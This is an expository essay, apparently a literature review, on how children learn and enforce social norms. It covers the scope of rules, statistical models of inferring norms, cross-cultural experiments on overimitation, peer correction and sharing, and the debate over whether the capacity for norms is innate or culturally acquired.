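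A child can learn from a general pronoun whom a practice covers, but not how seriously people take it. "You hold the nail with your fingers" is advice about hammering, and nobody would be indignant if a carpenter used pliers. An explicit rule from an adult has force but can leave the child unsure how general it is, as *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (2021) points out. When a mother tells her daughter to clean her room, the girl may wonder whether everyone should have a clean room or her mother just likes it that way.

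Wording also affects how closely children copy. In earlier work that the same paper describes, children copied a method of making a necklace more faithfully when an adult had described the activity as a convention than as a way to get a necklace. Children can infer a norm when an adult says nothing normative, as they did in the experiments on single actions, but wording can strengthen that inference.

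### Where a rule stops

Some rules apply only in certain places, as when children may run in the playground but not in the corridor. By three, children can restrict a rule to a place. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) used familiar objects that had their ordinary use at one spot and a special role in a game at another. Someone then used an object in the ordinary way at one of the two spots, which was a mistake only where the game was played. Three-year-olds protested when this happened at the game's spot but not at the other. Two-year-olds did not reliably tell the two apart. Nobody said where the game's rules applied, so the three-year-olds had worked it out from the location.

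Children also consider who broke a rule, but only for some rules. Schmidt and Rakoczy review a 2012 experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello in which preschoolers enforced conventional norms differently depending on whether the violator belonged to their own group, but applied moral norms equally to insiders and outsiders. Preschoolers also apply norms of instrumental rationality, such as using the end of a pen that writes, equally to both. This is sensible, since hitting hurts the victim no matter who does it and an upside-down pen doesn't write no matter who holds it, but there is no reason to expect a stranger to know or care how "we" play a game.

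The results with Hibbles and Glerks follow the same pattern, since children expected each group to keep to its own harmless habits. The distinction between moral and conventional rules therefore affects both how serious a child thinks a violation is and whom she thinks the rule binds. She needs some idea of why a rule exists before she can decide how widely it applies.

Conventional rules also depend on people's agreement, so people can change them. The three-year-olds in the sorting games hardly seemed to realise this, but by about five, children partly understand it. Grueneisen and Tomasello (2019) report in *Children use rules to coordinate in a social dilemma* that children of this age sometimes invent game rules with their peers and then hold everyone to them. They also accept that rules can change in certain circumstances. In *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*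 (2014), five-year-olds in groups of three worked on a task without adult guidance and made up their own norms about how to play. When they taught newcomers, they used more generic and objective language, although they had just invented the rules.

Inventing a rule for a game is easier than inventing one that will sometimes leave its inventor worse off. Grueneisen and Tomasello put 144 children, aged five or eight, into groups of four. Two children at a time steered toy trains toward each other on the same track. If one went straight and the other swerved, the first won three stickers and the second won one. If both went straight, the trains crashed and neither child got anything. A die determined who got which train, so a good rule would settle in advance which train goes straight, for instance always the blue one.

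The eight-year-olds readily agreed on impartial rules, but only after an adult suggested that they think of a rule. The five-year-olds did not. Groups that played by their own rules won more stickers and argued less. A five-year-old may therefore understand that people make rules without being able to use one to settle a conflict of interest.

### What a few violations reveal

Adults seldom spell out exactly what a rule covers. Partington and colleagues cite analyses of family conversation suggesting that young children rarely receive explicit instruction about moral rules, and that the instruction they do receive is mostly "No!" or "Don't!" Children also rarely hear whom a rule excludes. For example, a parent may say that adults can stay up late, and the child has to infer that she can't.

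Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that children can solve this problem with a statistical principle called the size principle, which also helps explain how they learn words. If a narrow rule and a broad rule both fit every example a learner has seen, the learner should favor the narrow one, and more strongly with each example. A child who hears "dog" used only for dogs should doubt that it means "animal", because if it did, someone would probably have used it for a cat by now.

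Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child in a nursery might carry 12 kinds of thing onto the reading rug, four of which are wet (paint, glue, clay and water). The rule could be narrow ("nothing wet on the rug"), with four kinds of violation, or broad ("nothing on the rug"), with 12. A child sees the teacher tell off a boy for bringing paint, which would break either rule. If the violations the child sees are a random sample, the chance that the first one involves paint is one in four under the narrow rule and one in 12 under the broad one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by three to one.

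If the next two violations involve glue and clay, each triples the odds again, and after three violations they are 27 to one in favour of the narrow rule. A child who started out thinking the broad rule nine times as likely as the narrow one would now think the narrow one three times as likely. But if the teacher ever tells someone off for bringing a toy lorry, the narrow rule must be wrong, however many wet examples came before.

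The calculation depends on how the examples reached the child. Suppose she asks the teacher about paint, then glue, then clay, instead of seeing a random sample of violations, and hears each time that it isn't allowed. Both rules predict the same answers, so the answers don't help her choose between them. Children might also bring paint to the rug far more often than anything else, and she would then learn little about how broad the rule is from a few scoldings over paint. To use the size principle, a learner needs some idea of why she is seeing these particular examples.

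Nichols and colleagues used the principle to explain why people end up with rules that are narrower than utilitarian ones. A utilitarian judges an action by its consequences, so a utilitarian rule might condemn letting harm happen as well as causing it. If every violation a child sees involves someone causing harm, a rule against causing harm fits those examples more closely. On this view, she can learn the rule without a special emotional reaction or an inborn moral grammar.

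Partington and colleagues also tested whether children use the size principle to infer whom a rule covers. Other researchers have proposed that children automatically assume a group's habits bind its members and no one else. If so, children would learn narrow rules simply because they think in terms of groups. If they are using the size principle, the relative size of the group should matter.

In one study, 480 adults imagined an island with about 100 inhabitants, called Hibbles and Glerks, some of whom wore ribbons. Participants saw four ribbon wearers, all from one group, and heard each time that "This is against the rule." They then judged whether it was also against the rule for a member of the other group to wear a ribbon. When the offenders' group made up 20% of the island, 28% of answers extended the rule to the other group. The figure was 39% when the two groups were equally large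 and 48% when the offenders' group made up 80%. When only one group lived on the island, participants applied the rule to a new kind of inhabitant 71% of the time. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon throughout, so a difference in the groups' habits cannot explain the trend.

In a second study, 120 children aged five to eight saw the 20% or the 80% version. The seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, as the adults did. The five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everybody, whichever group the offenders came from, although their own descriptions of the rule partly reflected the evidence.

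Even the adults applied the rule much more broadly than the size principle alone predicts. With seven ribbon wearers in the minority and 35 on the whole island, each offender favours the narrow rule by five to one, and four offenders, treated as independent draws, favour it by 625 to one. Yet more than a quarter of the adults' answers applied the rule to the other group too. Partington and colleagues found that both adults and children chose the broad rule more often than a statistical model that started with no preference for either rule.

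The younger children's answers fit neither account well. They ignored the statistics, but they also did not show the automatic bias toward thinking that a rule belongs to one group. Children in other studies did disapprove of a Glerk who eats what Hibbles eat, but they had learned that the groups behave differently, which is evidence of a boundary between them. On the island, both groups wore ribbons equally often. In *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir argue that researchers have used an ill-suited standard to call children biased. Whether a judgment is biased depends on what the child's evidence supports, and contrasting habits do support a rule that covers only one group.

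### Evidence or expectation?

Participants in the island experiment were told that a rule existed and had to work out whom it covered. The children who saw the snail shell had the harder problem of working out whether there was a rule at all, since nobody had broken or mentioned one. The size principle can't be used to decide this because it only compares rules with one another.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) uses the example of a newcomer watching other diners in a foreign cafeteria. Its model treats a norm as a constraint that everyone in the same situation shares, and a desire as belonging to one person. One diner who carries her tray back may just be tidy, but if everyone does it, including people in a hurry, a norm becomes a better explanation. The model predicted people's inferences well in two scenarios, and people seemed to separate the influence of norms from that of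 individual desires.

By this standard, a single action is almost no evidence for a norm. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that there are five equally natural ways to move a snail shell with a piece of wood, and a child sees a stranger use one of them. The chance of seeing that particular way is one in five if there is no norm, and also one in five if there is a norm but the child doesn't know which way it requires. She learns what the norm would be if there were one, but not whether there is one. If a second stranger independently does the same, the evidence favours a norm by five to one, because two people without a norm would match only a fifth of the time.

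A child who infers a norm from one action must therefore have expected one already or taken something else as evidence. In the 2011 experiment, the other evidence was the adult's confident manner. People are more likely to handle strange objects confidently when there is an established way to use them, so the adult's confidence was evidence of a norm, and children responded to it as a statistical learner would. Confidence could also come from personal habit, as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge. With the rubbish bag, the adult's surprise and laughter suggested that no established way existed. When children protested anyway, the norm must have come largely from their own expectations, if they had a norm in mind at all.

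The accident condition fits the same reasoning. Even if there were a proper way to move snail shells, a stranger who knocked one by mistake would not have shown it, so a child who strongly expected rules would still not know which one to enforce.

An expectation of this kind is compatible with the statistical account, because every statistical learner has to start from some initial odds. The two would conflict only if the expectation were too strong for evidence to change, and children do change their minds. They protest less when the adult improvises, and hardly at all when he acts by accident. Researchers still disagree about how strong the expectation is and whether it is reasonable. Nearly everything a three-year-old uses, from spoons to toothbrushes, has a proper use that she learned by watching someone. If she guessed that the next unfamiliar object has one too, she would often be right,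 whether she learned to expect this or was born expecting it. Following a rule that doesn't exist also does her little harm, whereas missing a real one may get her scolded.

The protest scores also raise doubts about whether all children share the expectation. In the junk experiment, children who had watched the stranger act deliberately protested in an average of 0.81 of the four tasks, or about one in five. If every child had been equally likely to protest in each task, the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how much they vary, would have been about 0.8. It was 1.17, which suggests that some children protested repeatedly while many never did. Those who protested may have believed more strongly in rules, or they may just have been bolder about correcting a puppet.

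## Do children in all societies learn norms the same way?

Max played daxing with German children, and Horner and Whiten recruited theirs from two Scottish nurseries. Children may expect a strange object to have a proper use because most things in their homes do. If so, children who grow up with fewer manufactured things may expect it less. Psychologists cannot test this with their usual samples. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, cite an estimate from the 2000s that 95% of psychological research concentrated on samples from 12% of the world's population. Since then, researchers have taken the sorting game, the puzzle box and a sharing game to villages, herding communities and forest camps.

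### Correcting a peer in eight societies

Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight from eight groups. In pilot tests at some rural sites, younger children had often been too shy to take part. Three groups lived in the cities of La Plata in Argentina, Leipzig in Germany and Pune in India. The other five were rural: Kikuyu farmers and Samburu herders in Kenya, Quechua farmers in Bolivia, the Wichí in Argentina, who live mainly from crafts, and the Haiǁom in Namibia, hunter-gatherers who settled only recently.

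The game consisted of a wooden box with two upright sticks and 16 blocks, which were red or blue and round or square. Half of the children learned to sort by colour and half by shape, from a video in which a native speaker of their language used impersonal wording such as "This is how you play this game." On another day, each child watched a peer who had learned the same rule. The researchers then formed new pairs in which one child had learned to sort by colour and the other by shape, but neither child knew that their rules differed. One child played and the other watched.

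Observers intervened about 3.6 times as often when the player broke their rule as when the player followed it (95% interval 2.3 to 5.4). They spoke up, pointed, shook their heads or moved the blocks themselves. The researchers' model estimated more interventions against the rule-breaker in every society, and the uncertainty ranges for the two situations overlapped only in Leipzig.

The Haiǁom children showed the largest difference between the two situations. Leipzig children intervened least, and the other six groups, urban and rural, were much alike. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected city children to intervene more, because in earlier work on fairness, adults in larger communities were readier to punish on others' behalf. They had thought the Haiǁom children might not intervene at all, because hunter-gatherers tend to be egalitarian and to tolerate disobedience in children.

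Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest that the game resembled the way Haiǁom children usually play, with little adult supervision and some roughness. For Leipzig, they point to a survey in which German adults approved less of confronting someone who breaks a norm than Indian and Argentinian adults did, and more of gossiping or doing nothing. Children may therefore learn both what counts as a violation and how people in their society respond to one.

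Children also intervened in different ways. In the three cities, they used commands such as "Don't do it" about as often as they appealed to the rule. In the five rural societies, they clearly preferred commands, and the Haiǁom children relied more on actions and gestures than on words. Children rarely held or pushed the other child in any society. In the daxing study, normative wording was the strictest sign that a child had a rule in mind. By that measure alone, rural children would seem to care less about rules than city children, although they stepped in at least as often.

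Commands are harder to interpret, though, and this experiment controls for other motives less well than the daxing study. Max made the same movements in both conditions, whereas the player in the sorting game did something different in each. An observer who was used to sorting by colour, or preferred it, had reason to object only when her peer sorted by shape. She also always met the rule-breaker second, when she may have felt bolder. Kanngiesser and colleagues think children protested mainly because the rule was broken, since children in earlier studies with other designs also protested more when rules conflicted.

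The impersonal wording of the video makes their reading more plausible, because it gave children in every society a reason to treat their way of sorting as the rule for everyone. But because of that wording, the experiment cannot show whether children everywhere infer a norm from a single unexplained action, as German three-year-olds seemed to when a stranger pushed a snail shell.

Only 20 of the 188 corrected players switched to the observer's rule. They had received an average of 22.3 interventions, compared with 8.8 for the players who kept their own rule. They may have given in to repeated correction, or observers may have intervened more often with players who were already wavering. The others had learned their rule from an adult, so they had little reason to think that a child of their own age knew better.

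### Copying useless steps outside Western cities

*Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition* (Nielsen and Tomaselli, 2010) compared children from an industrialised city with San children from remote communities in southern Africa. Both groups copied an adult's useless steps to a similar degree, whether or not they knew the adult. Nielsen and Tomaselli suggested that this copying, called overimitation, might be a universal human trait.

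Berl and Hewlett thought this conclusion was premature. The San groups had lived alongside Western society for decades and had some access to schools, as did the Aboriginal Australian children in a follow-up study. Berl and Hewlett therefore studied the Aka, who hunt and gather in the rainforest of the Central African Republic, and their neighbours the Ngandu, who farm. They tested 28 Aka and 29 Ngandu children aged four to seven, along with 14 Aka adults. About a third of each group saw no demonstration.

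The others watched a man from their own community take bubble gum out of a transparent box much like Horner and Whiten's. He tapped both sides of the box, slid open a door on top and tapped the barrier underneath, all of which did nothing. Then he opened the front door and took out the gum. He did this three times, then said "Your turn." Among the participants who then retrieved the gum, 60% of the Aka children skipped every useless step, compared with 15% of the Ngandu children and 11% of the Aka adults. In earlier British studies with a similar box, no child of that age had skipped all the useless steps.

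These percentages come from only 15 Aka and 13 Ngandu children. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many useless actions they performed (p = 0.40), although the Aka children made a smaller share of their insertions into the useless top hole (p = 0.03). The Aka children differed much more from the British children than from the Ngandu children.

Berl and Hewlett suggest several reasons why Aka children might copy less. The tools they handle may be easier to understand by looking than the push-button devices in Western homes, whose workings children cannot see. The Aka also value personal autonomy and treat older people as equals, whereas the Ngandu stress respect for elders. Children may copy a useless step partly out of deference to the person demonstrating it. Berl and Hewlett first trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate to the Aka, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined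 to take part out of deference to him.

They think schooling may be the most powerful explanation. Ngandu children go to school or have older siblings who do, while none of the Aka participants had ever attended. But nearly all the Aka adults copied useless steps, so people can evidently come to overimitate without going to school, although school might make them start earlier.

Overimitation does not always increase with age, however. In *Irrelevant-action imitation is short-term and contextual*, Kline, Gervais and colleagues (2019) gave a puzzle box to 86 people in Yasawa, Fiji, and 95 in Huatasani, Peru, about half of them children. In Yasawa, copying of useless steps increased through childhood and then levelled off, as it does in Western samples. In Huatasani, adults copied fewer useless steps than any other group at either site.

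Kline and colleagues tested the same people again a month later. Children and adults at both sites now performed fewer useless actions, but they were as good as before at copying the useful ones and reaching the goal. If they had thought the useless steps were a rule about the box, they should have kept performing them. Kline and colleagues conclude that copying these steps serves a short-term purpose and depends on the social setting of the demonstration. Forgetting could also play a part. People who forget a useful action can tell that something is missing, because the box will not open without it, but they get no such cue when they forget a step that has no effect.

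Comparisons between Namibia and Germany suggest that children differ more in how persistently they copy than in whether they copy. In a procedure that made few demands on memory and attention, about as many Haiǁom as German children copied at least one useless action, but the German children who did so copied more consistently from task to task. In another experiment, 125 Haiǁom, Ovambo and German children aged three to eight copied more when the adult was present than when she was absent, which suggests a social motive in all three groups. However, the children who copied more were no more eager to draw the adult back into an activity, so a general wish for company does not seem to explain the copying.

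### When children's sharing begins to follow the local norm

Experiments with game rules and puzzle boxes show how children deal with something new. To study when children adopt the norms of the adults around them, researchers need a norm that differs between societies. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) looked at sharing. In eight societies, 255 adults and 833 children aged four to 17 chose whether to keep two rewards or give one of them to an absent stranger. The groups ranged from city dwellers in Germany and the United States to Hadza foragers in Tanzania.

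Before choosing, each participant watched a video in which a local adult said that sharing was right, that keeping both rewards was right, or that either was fine. All the adult participants saw the neutral version. Afterwards, adults in seven of the societies said which of the other two messages was more correct. Among adults, 54% of Americans shared, compared with 20% of the Hadza and of the Shuar in Ecuador. People were more likely to share if they endorsed the generous message themselves, and also if others in their society tended to endorse it. The second result is consistent with people following social norms as well as their own convictions, but it comes from seven societies that differ in many other ways.

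Children under seven mostly kept both rewards instead of sharing, according to the University of York's *New study on sharing shows social norms play a role* (2019). After about age eight, their choices began to follow those of adults in their own society, and the relationship became statistically reliable after about ten. An earlier study led by Bailey House, described in Jarrett's *Comparing children's sharing tendencies across diverse human societies* (2013), likewise found that 326 children from six groups shared at similar levels until about age seven.

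The generous message made children share more, reliably from about age six or seven, and its effect grew with age. The selfish message made them share less, but its effect did not clearly change with age. House and colleagues had data on both messages from six societies, and a model in which responsiveness developed the same way everywhere fitted the data better than one in which it developed differently in each society. They see this as evidence of a universal psychology for responding to norms. But dividing the children by society, age and message left small groups, so they could have missed modest differences between societies.

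Three-year-olds insist on the rules of daxing, yet four- and five-year-olds are largely unmoved by an adult who says that sharing is right. The likely reason is that children give up a reward when they share but almost nothing when they correct a playmate. House and colleagues suggest that the willingness to follow norms that require a sacrifice develops in middle childhood. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* found that German children aged six to nine were more likely to share when told to share as they thought they ought to than when told to share as they wished. They seem to have known the norm without always acting on it. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* found that punishing others for selfishness also begins in middle childhood and develops along similar lines in six societies.

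However, a child who keeps both rewards has not necessarily broken a local norm. House points out that people in all eight societies share extensively, but in different situations. Where people share mainly with relatives and neighbours, local norms may not require children to share with an anonymous child in an experiment.

### Strangers, schools and unfamiliar boxes

Comparisons of this kind assume that the same procedure means the same thing to children everywhere. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) doubt this in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*. In most studies, the demonstrator is an adult the child does not know, although in many communities children learn from siblings, grandparents and neighbours. Researchers also seldom report how long they spent getting to know a child before the test. Nielsen and Tomaselli found that familiarity made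 no difference, but the Aka children who refused to take part show that the demonstrator's identity can matter a great deal.

How often children copy useless actions can depend more on the task than on their society. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, showed French city children and Serbian village children how to make a hook from a pipe cleaner. Only about a third of those who saw an extra, useless action copied it, and cultural background made no difference. European children copy far more on a puzzle box, so a gap between two societies tested on different tasks may be due to the tasks.

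Puzzle boxes also contain a treat, which suggests that the point is to get it out, and some children may want the treat more than others do. Many customs have no visible result. Marin and colleagues mention Nahua children in Mexico who help prepare bread offerings for their ancestors on the Day of the Dead. Children who skip useless taps on a box might still follow every step of a ritual. Scoring can also hide differences, because most researchers record only whether a child performed an action. A child who taps once scores the same as one who copies the adult's three taps exactly. This would matter where people care about the number of repetitions in a prayer or the depth of a bow.

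The effects of schooling are hard to separate from those of other differences between societies. The Ngandu and the Aka differ in their access to school, but also in farming and respect for elders. Comparing children in the same community who do and do not attend school would be more informative, provided that their families did not already differ in other ways.

The evidence is strongest that children in very different societies copy other people's useless actions and correct peers who break the rules of a game. How much they do so, how they do it and when they start all vary. German children copied useless steps more persistently than Haiǁom children, but in a separate experiment with different children, those from Leipzig corrected their peers least and Haiǁom children most. Because the findings come from separate experiments, the contrast is tentative. If it holds, societies cannot be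 ranked on a single scale of how norm-minded their children are, and how much children in one society copy is a poor guide to how readily they would correct a peer.

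## Are children born with a capacity for norms, or do they learn it?

Children in very different societies copy useless actions and correct playmates who break the rules of a game. They may be born with a capacity for this, or they may acquire it because people everywhere bring up children in some of the same ways. Nearly all researchers agree that children learn the particular norms of their group, just as they learn the language spoken around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions theorists who think a few rules may also be inborn, perhaps against incest or deliberate harm. But the main dispute is whether the abilities children use to learn norms evolved for that purpose.

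### A mechanism that evolved for norms

In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit two mental mechanisms that deal only with norms. An acquisition mechanism detects behaviour that indicates a norm, infers what the norm requires, and passes this to an execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the norm, recognises the situations it covers, and makes the person want to follow it and to punish those who don't. On this model, children are born with the mechanisms but learn the particular norms. This would explain why every known society has norms, although their content varies.

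Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich (2011), among others, explain such a mechanism by the joint evolution of genes and culture. Once people lived by learned standards that their group enforced, someone who picked up the standards quickly could join in producing food, raising children and dealing with outsiders. Over many generations, this would have favoured genes that made people better at learning norms.

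Sripada and Stich published their model before the daxing study, but it applies easily to that study. When the adult names the game and treats tipping as a mistake, the child's acquisition mechanism registers a rule. When Max tips the board, the child's execution mechanism detects a violation and she wants to stop it. She can learn a useless step as a rule in the same way, because the acquisition mechanism responds to signs that people expect an action, whether or not the action achieves anything. Henrich adds that copying too much may waste an individual's effort but benefit the group, whose members pass on their norms and skills more reliably.

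In a 1992 model, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can keep any behaviour in place, even a costly and harmful one. If people evolved a disposition to punish because it stopped others from living off the group's efforts, the same disposition could also lead a child to defend an arbitrary rule, such as using the bat in a made-up game.

Sripada and Stich saw four signs that the mechanisms behind norms were innate. Norms exist in all societies, and they govern matters that affect survival and reproduction, such as food and sex. Children distinguish rules from mere habits by the age of three to five, and learn to punish violations without anyone teaching them to. People also follow norms for their own sake, as when they tip in a restaurant they will never return to.

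### A motive to do things together

Michael Tomasello, one of the psychologists behind the daxing study, thinks humans evolved to form goals together, so that each partner thinks of an activity as something "we" are doing. Psychologists call this capacity shared intentionality. A child who has it will come to hold her partner to what they are doing together, even though the capacity did not evolve specifically for norms.

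Tomasello's evidence comes largely from comparisons with other apes. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* (Tomasello, 2023) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees showed no preference between getting the same food alone and getting it with a partner, while young children overwhelmingly chose to work together. Chimpanzees also stopped cooperating as soon as they had their own reward, whereas children carried on until their partner had hers. In other studies, children waited for a partner to agree before they started, warned her if they had to leave, and often apologised for breaking a commitment. When a partner did not keep to the agreed activity, they protested, saying things like "You have to do it this way."

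On this theory, children inherit the motive to act jointly and learn what "we" do. Eighteen-month-olds correct a partner who departs from the way "we" play, and three-year-olds begin to speak for a wider group. The theory also explains why a child copies a useless tap, since that is how "we" do it, and why she defends an arbitrary rule, since the rule is binding because the players agreed to it rather than because it is useful.

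The comparison with apes shows that humans are different, but not why. Unlike a chimpanzee, a three-year-old has grown up among people who invite her to join in, thank her for waiting and ask her to say sorry. In *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, Zoh, Chang and Crockett (2021) suggest that shared intentionality may be an evolutionary adaptation to larger and more complex groups, or that people may have gradually discovered better ways to collaborate and taught them to later generations. If the second explanation is right, Tomasello could be correct about how norms develop from joint activity but wrong that the starting point is inborn.

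### A capacity that children put together

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks children can start with less. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), she compares the adult capacity for norms to reading. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for reading, yet children who learn to read acquire specialized skills that eventually become automatic. Heyes calls such a skill a cognitive gadget. Cultural evolution shapes these gadgets, because groups whose ways of thinking work well pass them on to more people.

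In her account, humans inherit better learning and memory than other apes, a tendency to pay attention to faces and voices, and a strong liking for social rewards such as smiles. But these help a child learn anything from other people, whether a norm or the name of an animal.

Heyes argues that societies could all have invented norms without inheriting a mechanism for them, because they face similar problems of cooperation. The importance of norms doesn't show that they are inborn either, since reading is important in many societies and nobody is born with a capacity specific to it. Children's early enforcement of norms would be evidence of an inborn mechanism only if it began before they could have learned it. Noam Chomsky made this kind of argument about language, known as the poverty of the stimulus. He argued that if children know more than their experience could have taught them, they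 must have inherited the rest. Heyes accepts the logic but points out that Sripada and Stich never showed that children's experience was too poor for them to learn norms from it. Adults reveal their attitudes to rules all day in casual remarks and emotional reactions, even when they are not trying to teach.

She argues that people may follow norms for their own sake because they have learned to enjoy actions that others regularly rewarded. The philosopher Daniel Kelly takes a middle view in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*. He sees a powerful case for a psychological system dedicated to norms, but no convincing case yet that this system has its own kind of motivation.

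Heyes also doubts that people have a special drive to punish. In everyday life, they rarely make a sacrifice to punish someone who has wronged a stranger, at least when nobody is watching. They may do it more often in economic games because they want to impress the experimenter. Laboratory rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight, so a desire for aggression does not require norms.

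### Compliance, enforcement and commentary

Heyes defines the capacity for norms by three kinds of behaviour, to avoid assuming that people carry rules in their heads. Compliance is doing what one's group approves of and avoiding what it forbids. Enforcement is reacting positively to people who do what is approved and negatively to people who don't. Commentary is saying what people ought or ought not to do. She thinks compliance and enforcement begin without any idea of a norm, but commentary requires one.

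A toddler who hands over a toy gets a hug, so she does it again. She can also learn by watching another child get a hug. After enough repetitions, the act itself feels good and the hug becomes unnecessary. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children, who may first have stood up for adults to win approval or escape punishment, and later did so by reflex. A child can learn these behaviors the same way she learns to reach for a toy, and rats and birds can learn this way too.

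Enforcing norms requires even less inborn capacity. Humans and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike the unexpected. Approved behaviour is usually common, so it feels comfortable to watch, while a violation is often a surprise. If the violation puts an observer in a bad mood, she is less friendly to the violator, which discourages the violation even if she doesn't intend it to.

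Commentary comes later, because it depends on language and on understanding what others expect. A child who has been sharing because it makes people smile comes to see that they smile or scold because they expect her to share. She can then think about rules as rules. Conversation also teaches her to interpret vague good and bad feelings as guilt, shame or indignation. Heyes thinks these explicit thoughts become more influential in middle childhood, but that the earlier habits continue to operate underneath them throughout life.

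Some of her evidence for this last stage is indirect. Children who say words such as "must" and "should" more often tend to have parents who do too, but parents and children also share genes. At three, Chinese children begin to favour people they have seen helping others, while German children begin at five. This suggests that upbringing affects the timing, although an inborn mechanism could also respond to what a culture emphasises. Stronger support comes from a study in which six-year-olds, who usually cannot draw the moral from a story, did so when they explained the story to an adult. This shows that explaining helps children use what they know, but not that it gave them the capacity to understand a moral.

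### What the protesting child may be doing

Heyes applies the same approach to experiments with infants and preschoolers. In some well-known studies, infants prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them. She cites brain recordings that suggest this preference uses the same processes that make infants approach or avoid objects, and a computer model that reproduces the preference by simple association. She could also explain the results of Köster and Hepach's pupil study by association.

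In Heyes's account, a three-year-old who has watched an adult move an odd object copies him because adults have rewarded her for copying in similar situations, and because she has just seen the movement and finds it familiar. She copies it whether or not it achieves anything, since she is tracking what people do and what has brought her approval. When Max does something else, she is surprised and expects to miss that approval, so she uses words that have worked for her before, such as "No!" and "must", to get the familiar action back. Heyes thinks this is more likely than a judgment about norms, because the child has seen one person do the action once, and nobody has approved of it.

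The simplest version of this account, in which the child only wants the familiar back, does not easily explain results that were already available. In the rubbish-bag experiment, children protested about four times as much when Max did something different after a stranger's deliberate action as when he did so after the stranger's accident, although his action should have been about as unfamiliar in both cases. Familiarity alone also cannot explain why children in the daxing study objected to tipping, since the adult had shown them both tipping and pushing.

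Heyes's account can explain these results if it relies on reward as well as familiarity. Adults presumably reward children more for copying deliberate actions than for copying slips. And a child who has learned that "daxing" goes with the bat will find tipping surprising only after Max says he is going to dax. Heyes does say that children track how often something has happened under similar circumstances. But if we can decide afterwards which circumstances count as similar, the account can explain almost any pattern of protest. To make it testable, she would have to specify in advance which circumstances the child has learned to treat as similar.

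### The published replies

In a 2023 commentary, Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy defend shared intentionality as a middle way. They accept much of Heyes's criticism of inborn norm mechanisms, and agree that what children are born with is not specific to norms and that explicit rules come from culture. They reject her claim that young children track only how often people do things and the consequences. Even an ordinary intention can succeed or fail, so a child who understands what someone is trying to do has a basic idea of getting something right.

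In support, Schmidt and colleagues list experiments in which two- and three-year-olds took account of whether the players had agreed to a rule, whether someone who broke a rule acted freely, who owned an object and who was entitled to use it. Many of these studies controlled for how familiar and regular the actions were, so the children cannot all have been defending the familiar. The evidence is weaker in Rakoczy's pretend meal study, where the adult had already pretended to eat the carrots with the child, so chewing the knife was less familiar as well as wrong within the pretence. They conclude that children who sort actions into appropriate and inappropriate this selectively are already engaged in what Heyes calls commentary.

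Heyes answered the commentaries in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022). She praises the experiments but objects that researchers have developed the theory of shared intentionality "in isolation". They predict that children will protest in one condition and not in another, find this pattern, and count it as confirmation. She wants them to choose conditions in which a specific rival theory predicts the opposite result.

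This is a fair complaint about the design of many studies, but their results are still evidence. If children protest at one of two equally familiar actions, that counts against an explanation based on familiarity, even if the researchers were not testing Heyes's account. It does not count against an explanation based on rewards, because hardly any of these studies controlled what the children had already learned from rewards.

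Other commentators accept more of Heyes's view but question the details. The philosopher Kim Sterelny suspects that people think about norms with ordinary reasoning, and that only the subject matter is special. If so, there would be no gadget. Heyes concedes that he may be right. She cites evidence that people reason about permission and obligation with rules they have learned for those topics, but admits that specialists still dispute it and that it comes mostly from testing Westerners with a single puzzle. Westra and Andrews (2023) are broadly sympathetic but think that an even wider range of processes contributes to norms. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity’s Genes*, extend her argument to how people think about groups. Heyes welcomes this, though she does not think that inherited ways of thinking about groups would undermine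 her theory.

Critics of Heyes's earlier work on gadgets objected that if a capacity is useful for long enough, natural selection should favour people who need less teaching to acquire it, until it becomes an instinct. Heyes replies that this need not happen when people can acquire the capacity easily and reliably through culture. She also discusses fear of snakes, a favourite example of an inborn preparation to learn. Snakes attract people's attention more than flowers do, but people seem to learn to fear both by the same process, and to lose the fear at the same rate. Evolution has apparently changed what people notice more than how they learn. Her reply shows that a useful capacity need not become an instinct, but it doesn't rule out that evolution has shaped the capacity for norms.

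### What would tell the theories apart

Heyes proposes experiments on protest that she says have yet to be done. If she is right, making Max's right and wrong actions equally familiar to the child beforehand should weaken the protest. Researchers could also first reward the child for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If protest comes from reward learning, the child should then object when Max copies the adult. If the child is applying an inborn sense of norms, neither treatment should make much difference.

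The reward experiment doesn't clearly separate the two theories, because an adult who smiles each time a child does the opposite of a demonstration may be teaching the child a new rule. If so, the acquisition mechanism that Sripada and Stich proposed should pick up the rule, and both theories would predict the reversal. Having a machine give the rewards would help, for example a box that drops a sticker whenever the child does the opposite. General reward learning should respond to the stickers, while a mechanism for learning what people expect should respond much less.

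Kim and colleagues found that an early brain response differed between children who protested and children who stayed silent, and this finding is similarly ambiguous. Heyes considers it consistent with her view because the response was quick and automatic. But Sripada and Stich also describe much of their mechanism as automatic, so the response's speed alone doesn't show which view is right.

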